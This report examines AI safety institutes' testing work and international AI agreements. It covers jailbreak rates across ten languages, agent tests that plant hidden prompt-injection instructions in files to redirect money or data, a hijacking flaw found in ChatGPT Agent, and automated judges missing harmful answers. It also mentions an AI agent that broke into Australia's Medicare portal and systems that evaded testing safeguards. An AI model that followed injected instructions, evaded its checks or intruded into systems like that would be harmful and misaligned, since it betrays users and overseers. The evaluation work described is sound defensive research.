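CAISI has had three leaders this year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as acting head of CAISI.

An executive order on 2 June gave much of the work to other agencies. It set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, responsible for deciding which models meet the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Giving this access is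 still voluntary.

The US administration finished designing its voluntary AI safety tests in August, but an official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not released the testing framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

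CAISI also published less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the government carried out the June order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House directors about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, ABC News still said CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the pause was either delayed or incomplete.

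On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. CAISI's situation has changed in a few ways since then:

- It has its new name, which follows Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".
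- It appears to be moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.
- By November, two former officials were telling the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to one of its offices informally.

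CAISI has not gained legal powers, and it does not seem to be growing. All six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page, last updated the day after the signing, were closed to new applicants. The administration had also not explained how it would check whether companies kept the accord's promises.

Critics fear that officials close to the president could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that the move will bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be right. Technical staff who work near decision-makers are harder to ignore, but foreign institutes may trust their results less, especially if they cannot see the tests.

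### When a finding changed a product

The clearest public examples of what safety institutes can do are security flaws that they found and developers fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

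OpenAI also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them led to engineering changes. Anthropic said the same month that a jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards.

More recent evidence favours the British institute. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British testers and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether it influenced those models.

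These accounts come mainly from the developers, who have reason to publicise the problems they fixed but little reason to mention the advice they rejected. Still, the accounts show that testing can make a product safer even when the testers have no legal power, at least when the fix is cheap and the company wants it anyway.

Institutes find it much harder to influence a decision to hold back a profitable model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called a chaotic step. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet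 members and business leaders. There seems to be no public case in which an institute's finding alone stopped a release.

### Criticisms and replies

Voluntary access works best with developers that have the least to hide. A company that expects a bad result can refuse the test, delay it or offer a weaker version of the model. Even a cooperative company may withhold some models, such as the internal model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. An institute that depends on developers for continued access also has a reason to soften its public criticism of them, and Araujo and colleagues noted concerns that closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality.

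The usual reply is that companies have their own reasons to grant access. Araujo and colleagues argued that companies which refused could face tougher rules later, and that government bodies can use sensitive information from other agencies, which private testers lack. Five major developers have signed agreements with CAISI, and some have handed over models before release, which gives the argument some support. The argument is weaker where a government has promised not to regulate. The sudden ban on Fable may have restored some of the threat of tougher rules, but a company cannot easily learn how to avoid a ban that follows no published standard.

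Testing also lags behind releases. Thirty days is not long to study a model that can work by itself for hours on thousands of kinds of task, and an update can make the results out of date. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing. CAISI has responded by building systems for running large evaluations quickly and by continuing to test models after release. Late tests are useful for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still change it. An institute can test a released open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but the results are much less useful because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

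The institutes' lack of power to stop a release seems odd compared with other safety testing. ABC News compared AI with cars, where American government researchers publish crash test results and set national standards. But a crash dummy's injuries predict a person's injuries quite well, while no AI test yet predicts harm that reliably, and a regulator that blocked models using poor tests would make serious mistakes. That is a good reason to improve the tests before requiring models to pass them, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose whether to take part, since better tests need more access to models.

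Institutes' work overlaps with that of standards bodies, and some analysts also worry about duplication, but the two do somewhat different jobs. A standards committee can spend years agreeing on a text, while an institute can try a new test on a model due out next month and tell the committee whether it works. CAISI is also part of NIST, which already works with standards bodies, so the United States can resolve much of the overlap within one agency.

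A more serious problem arises when one body both writes a test and decides who has passed, because nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the NSA's role under the June order for this reason. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. The extra check would take time, and the government has at most 30 days with each model.

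## What have the institutes achieved by testing together?

Between late 2024 and mid-2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran three joint testing exercises and published the results. The work uncovered errors in their own tests and gave them shared tools, test questions in ten languages and, eventually, written guidance. It did not show whether any leading AI system is safe. Each exercise aimed to improve testing methods, and the models tested are now old; all those the Network named came out in 2024. In its summary of the second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network asked readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

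| | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed |
| Main subject | Whether three teams get the same scores | Safeguards in ten languages | AI agents in nine languages |

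### Why the same model gets different scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B model on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, members knew that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to be informative. They mainly wanted to find out whether separate teams would get the same score.

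When the three institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Singaporean and American teams had used the same examples. The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. A model that runs out of space before it finishes reasoning gets no marks, even if it was about to give the right number. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

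A six-point difference can matter a lot if a rule depends on the score. If a law had required at least 90%, the same model would have failed in Singapore and passed in Britain and the United States. Every question in this test has one correct answer, but in most safety tests someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, which leaves more room for disagreement.

The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to see whether the model would make up answers. This time they deliberately prompted the model differently.

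| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, improved for this test | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the model's output that was correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer that the model produced. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so a model needs to do well on both to score high.

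The highest and lowest scores are more than nine points apart, even though nobody made a mistake. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which is what a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, which may matter more to a school choosing a reading assistant. The Network suggested reporting a range of scores across different prompting methods, which is less misleading than a single score but harder to write into a rule.

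On a third benchmark, the American team found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team had given the model worked examples in English even when testing it in other languages, so the test may have exaggerated the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the language tests in the second exercise. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

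The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories of harm: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated these into the other nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran them all through both models. A third model then graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language graded it again. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

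On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, by roughly 10–15% at most.

Some results were bad despite that fairly reassuring figure. The models did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japan's institute reported that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

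It's also hard to know how much of each gap came from the model and how much from the test:

- **Translation:** an English prompt asked the model to "forge" somebody's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent.
- **Local law:** Canadian graders found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.
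- **Language of the reply:** the models rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One replied in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time.
- **Nonsense:** some Telugu answers were so garbled that graders could mark them as safe, although the model had not refused anything.

Graders can also disagree about the same answer. The English and French graders saw similar replies to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader judged the reply detailed enough to help someone do it. Vij and colleagues estimated that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, so disagreement between graders may explain up to a fifth.

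### Can a model do the grading?

Human graders are slow and expensive, so an institute with thousands of answers to grade would like to use a model instead. In six of the ten languages, the model's grades differed from the human graders' more than 5% of the time. The rate was 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin, 8.9% for Farsi, 8.3% for French and 6.7% for Korean.

The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but still gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it still helped the user run the test.

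Overall disagreement rates make the judge look better than it was. Japan's institute published a detailed breakdown for 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | Rejected by people | Also rejected by the judge | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 19 |

For the first model, the judge and the human graders agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 360 of 400 cases, or 90%, but the judge missed 40 of the 81 bad answers, about half. For the second model, it missed nearly two-thirds of the bad answers. Because most answers are harmless, a judge can have a high agreement rate and still be poor at finding harmful answers, which is its purpose.

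The judge rejected no answer in this set that people accepted. An institute could therefore trust its rejections and have people check only its approvals, but that would save little work, because the judge approved 359 of the first model's 400 answers. The true disagreement may also be larger, because the Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them.

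### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

In the third exercise, the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. An agent can do harm through its actions, so testers have to check each step it takes as well as its final message. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The institutes wrote or adapted simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, so that an agent could attempt a fraud without hurting anyone.

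The tasks came in three types. In some, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if the attack failed and it didn't refuse the user's request. The remaining tasks were innocent but vague or risky. For example, if the user asked the agent to send a document to "Alex" and the address book listed two people with that name, a good agent would ask which one.

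Model A was a large closed model and Model B a smaller open-weight one. The table gives overall pass rates, using the English figures from the Canadian institute's analysis.

| Language | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |
| Lowest of the nine languages | 33 | 14 |
| Average of the nine languages | 46 | 23 |

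These rates are much lower than in the chatbot tests, but they do not mean that Model A behaved dangerously in more than half of its tasks, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not get the tools to work. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The pass rate therefore does not distinguish dangerous agents from useless ones. France's institute concluded that testers should look at each type of task separately. In Hindi, for instance, Model A passed 61% of the tasks with hidden instructions, while Model B passed only 11%.

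An agent can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task. On tasks about sensitive information, Model B scored 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's researchers thought this was because the agent was worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi. In many tasks where the agents started a harmful action, they completed it in English but got only partway in Farsi. The researchers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. If they are right, a good score in a less common language may get worse with the next model, even if nobody weakens its safeguards.

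Small differences between languages mean little here. With 156 tasks and a true pass rate near 50%, chance can move a result by about 8 points in either direction, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Model A's 6-point gap between English and French could easily be due to chance. Its English result was also inconsistent, at 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section, with no explanation for the difference.

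The two judge models did worse than the single judge had done with chatbots. One disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges were usually too lenient. When an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, the judges classified the request as harmless. The rates are not strictly comparable with those from the second exercise because the models and tasks had changed, but long records of an agent's actions seem harder to grade than single answers.

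### Hacking tests and the number of attempts

Britain led the hacking tests in the second and third exercises. In the second, its institute ran Mistral Large through 800 attempts on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and 130,000 on a private French benchmark. Because members had agreed on their prompts beforehand and all read the results in Inspect, the British testing software, they spent much less time reconciling results than in the pilot.

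In the third exercise, the members looked at which settings change a score. The AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The others were Britain and Australia. The three gave two open-weight models, E and F, the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or getting into a system. It normally got ten attempts, and the testers changed one setting at a time.

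Most changes made little difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but more tokens did not help because it kept repeating plans that had already failed. Model F usually ended its failed attempts much earlier.

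Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, affected Model E but not Model F. Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. (The report's summary of key findings swaps the two models.) Model F was probably unaffected because other settings stopped it from choosing very unlikely words. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still be running different tests.

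The number of attempts mattered too. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 39. Two institutes can therefore publish very different scores from the same data if one reports the average success rate and the other counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds. The average is better for measuring reliability, while the second method is better for estimating what an attacker who can keep trying could do. The uncertainty shrank little after about five attempts, so future testers could save money by stopping there, at least with similar models and tasks.

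Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A stronger model might have worked around these problems, but a government that relied on the scores could have underestimated how well the models hack.

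Finding these faults was probably the most useful result of the three exercises. An institute testing alone might have published Singapore's first maths score or blamed a model for a missing file. But errors in the 2025 hacking tests did relatively little harm, because nobody was using the results to decide whether to release a model.

### A new name and written guidance

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed the Network's new name, which replaces "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change may also have been partly political, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their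 names earlier that year.

The new name describes the joint exercises fairly well, as they had always been about measurement. But it no longer tells the public that the purpose of measuring is safety. This makes the network harder to criticise if nothing gets safer, because good measurement is now enough to do the job its name describes.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight areas in which members agreed. Evaluators should:

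1. decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
3. choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in normal use;
4. check the quality of their results, for example by reading records of what the model did;
5. report each evaluation separately;
6. make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
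7. give estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic;
8. consider different languages and cultures.

Few researchers would object to anything on this list, which is partly why ten governments could agree on it. Several items address earlier problems. Following the third would have explained the reading scores in the pilot, and following the fourth would have exposed the misnamed file. The list sets no pass marks and does not say which dangers a government should test for.

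Members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

The Network completed its first best practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute, the guidance is mainly for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models made by someone else. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and find bugs. The guidance is voluntary and builds on NIST AI 800-2, an earlier American document.

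Individual institutes also published answers to three of the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about priorities. France advised first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a quick, inexpensive test before a thorough one. These papers are useful, but each gives one member's view and does not bind the other nine.

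Members planned to work on guidance for testing agents next. This guidance is overdue because the agents they tested in 2025 often got stuck or gave up, unlike the one behind the Medicare breach of June 2026. The gap between tests is also getting long. A November 2026 study found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025.

### Who ran the tests?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines which institutes had real control over the joint exercises and which had only helped. It covers ten institutes and three exercises, with one record for each institute in each exercise. There are 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third exercise.

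For each record, the researchers noted whether the institute had helped design the tests and whether it had run the models itself.

| Institute | Exercises with a known role | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
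| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise, or part of one, also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew from grading Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. Some of its material mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service many Kenyans use, which testers in Singapore or London might not have thought of. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method.

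Adan and colleagues argued that an institute in this position can take part without gaining the ability to test models independently. There is no public evidence, for example, that Kenya has the computing power or model access to check whether a new model helps with mobile payment fraud. They recommended that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would probably make exercises slower and more expensive, but it would give the Network more teams that can repeat a test and catch mistakes.

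The records are good evidence of how the Network divided the published work but much weaker evidence of what each institute can do, as Adan and colleagues acknowledged. "Not documented" means only that no report mentions a model run. Leaders may have described their own work more fully than anyone else's. The pilot report named only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records contain no information about the institute's role. Canada may have agreed to specialise in languages. It is a rich country with a funded institute, so its lack of documented model runs suggests that poverty does not fully explain Kenya's.

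Sources also disagree about who led the third exercise. Seah and colleagues named only Singapore and Britain as leaders, and Adan and colleagues recorded Japan as a contributor that ran no models. But the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan as a third leader. If that is right, Japan is an exception to the pattern of leaders running the models.

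The study has weaker evidence for a link between how well automated judges did in a language and how much control the participants who speak it had. In the third exercise, the judges did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Adan and colleagues connected this with how little control participants who speak such languages had. They accepted that they could not establish causation from the records. The second exercise adds to the doubt, because the judge did worst there in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. Differences in the judge models, the tasks and the strictness of human graders could explain much of this.

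It is also easy to read too much into the American absence from the third exercise, because the Network gave no public reason for it and the exercise's hacking tests used a version of Cybench that CAISI, the American institute, had built and put online. Other members can keep using that version, but they cannot count on CAISI to update it or to explain an odd result. In the pilot, the institutes got their scores to agree by talking through odd results together.

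## What have governments agreed, and do signatories keep their promises?

Governments and companies have made at least eight major sets of promises about AI since 2019, with no penalty for breaking any of them. Most of the companies that promised to publish a safety policy have done so. They have done worse on promises that take more money or effort to keep, or that outsiders cannot easily check. Governments' record is harder to measure, but they have missed at least one important target they set themselves.

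| Agreement | Who signed | Main promise or request | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | OECD members and other adherents | Fit national policy to five broad principles | The OECD reviews policies |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 | Developers should take 11 actions | Developers report on themselves |
| Seoul Declaration (May 2024) | Ten countries and the EU | Cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusion | Nobody |
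| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety policy and hold back models that are too risky | Nobody officially |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries and organisations | Make AI open, inclusive and safe | Nobody |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Widen access to AI and share voluntary tools | Nobody |
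| Call for Control (September 2026) | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Ask for mandatory tests and consider a new institution | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Share evaluations, safety duties and incident warnings | National authorities, where they have set standards |

### The earlier agreements

The OECD Principles cover growth and wellbeing, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. They are so general that a government can honour them with a national AI strategy and a few guidelines, which made them easy to adopt. Later texts borrowed a lot of their vocabulary.

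The Hiroshima code is more practical. Its 11 actions include testing models before and after release, reporting what the models can and cannot do, and protecting them from theft. There was no system for checking whether developers followed the code until February 2025, when the OECD opened a reporting framework. Developers answer a long questionnaire covering seven areas, such as how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers.

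The governments' declaration in Seoul was vague, but the companies' promises were quite exact. Each company promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them, and to publish its policy before the next summit, in France. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a reckless company could comply by setting them very high. Some signatories were from non-democratic states, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

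The next two summits drew more governments but committed them to less. China and India signed the Paris statement of February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. A year later both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which consisted mainly of broad aims and voluntary initiatives and appears not to have required signatories to stop doing anything.

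G7 leaders took up AI again at Evian in June 2026, where they promised closer ties and discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The Paris signatories later named the Evian meeting among the efforts they were building on.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, during a month of public alarm about AI agents. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. It makes three requests, each addressed to a different group:

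1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

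The word "mandatory" appears in the Call's request to companies, which can make a test mandatory only for their own staff. The leaders did not ask governments to require testing by law, or promise to do so themselves. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the European Union, where the AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them. The Call created no new domestic duty for the other 12.

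The third request is the most ambitious, though the word "explore" does not commit anyone to a result. An institution that could verify what developers were doing would make cheating easier to detect. But the leaders did not say whether it would inspect companies itself or rely on national bodies. They also set no capability thresholds, so for now nothing would trigger a meeting.

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. The 22 names listed include Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and two people from Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined in between, or the later count may have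 included Finland twice.

The list is unusual in other ways:

- Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on it at launch.
- Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed, and none of them is a democracy.
- Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed too, which gives the Call a wider geographical spread than most texts about frontier models.
- None of the 20 countries hosts the companies that build the most capable models.

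Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach on 19 September, but he did not tell the public until 24 September. Between those dates, his name appeared under a request for governments to share reports of serious incidents. The leaders had presumably been negotiating the text for some time, so the breach may not have influenced his decision to sign. But the delay shows how vague the word "shared" is, since the text sets no deadline and does not say who should receive a report.

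Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls that week for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November went further because companies signed it alongside governments. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

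The first of its three commitments is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared standards and tools. Signatories named the Network as a body that could make results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare models much more easily than they can from today's system cards.

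In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This is the closest the declaration comes to a binding rule, but its force comes entirely from national law. A developer in the Netherlands must comply with the AI Act, but the promise does not yet require anything in a country that has set no standards for frontier models.

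The third commitment is to share information and give early warning of serious incidents. It covers exchanges among companies, among governments, and between companies and governments. Signatories would try to classify incidents in the same way, so that an incident rated "serious" in Tokyo would get the same rating in Ottawa.

The wording varies a great deal in strength, as the text published by the Government of the Netherlands shows.

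| Subject | Who promises | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "Commit", with no condition |
| Helping independent evaluators | Developers | "Commit", but "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "Commit", for operations "within their control" |
| People stripping safeguards from open-weight models | Developers | "Acknowledge" the risk |
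| Publishing evaluation findings | All signatories | "Agree", if the findings are "non-sensitive" |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" to clarify it |
| Safe channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "Commit to offer" them |
| A mechanism for cooperating on incidents | All signatories | Explore "whether" one would help |

Some of these hedges are sensible. The company signatories include Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. An image generator doesn't need to be tested for its ability to run a cyberattack, so a duty proportionate to the risk makes sense for a group this varied. The phrase "within their control" is also realistic, because a developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

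Another hedge weakens the declaration more. Developers will support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently lets no outsider test its models could argue that refusing is its existing practice. The declaration would be much stronger if it specified who decides what is appropriate, because the current wording leaves that to the developer.

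The shutdown promise is probably the most useful of the developers' commitments, because it covers training and internal use. Earlier promises dealt mainly with models that companies were about to release, which left out agents like the one behind the Medicare breach. But a shutdown switch would have done little in that case until somebody noticed the intrusion, which took up to 54 days. The declaration also sets no deadline for reporting, so if OpenAI repeated its 83-day delay now, it would not clearly violate the declaration.

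#### Who signed and who didn't

The published versions differ slightly. The first text from the Prime Minister of Canada listed ten companies, including Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that is missing from the Dutch list of nine. It also recorded support from four civil society groups, including LawZero, which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, and SaferAI, a French organisation that rates companies' risk management. The Canadian text says that the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification" to that list. The Canadian text was probably an earlier draft. Even with verification included, the agreement has nobody to carry it out.

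The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Google's absence matters a lot because the text is about frontier models. Google DeepMind has a separate testing agreement with CAISI, but Google has not promised to report incidents to the signatory governments or to publish findings in their format.

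The two declarations of autumn 2026 also attracted different groups of governments. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both the Call's launch list and the Paris list. France, Japan and Britain signed in Paris but were not among the Call's first signatories, while Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore did the reverse. Of the Network's ten members, South Korea and the United States appear on neither list. Diplomats who want to merge the two efforts could start with 24 countries and the European Commission, though these signatories have not all agreed to the same things.

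CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, similarly said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how well they would work without the two leading AI powers. These criticisms are fair. Stricter terms might have driven away some of the companies, but when a promise places no burden on signatories, signing it reveals little about them.

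Three days later, Britain and Norway followed up with the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence. This is another voluntary commitment, so it is better evidence of diplomatic interest than of compliance.

### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has proposed a more permanent arrangement, a worldwide body for "technology stability" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney backed the idea in mid-September 2026. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with some G20 countries on 18 September and with G7 counterparts on 22 September. Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

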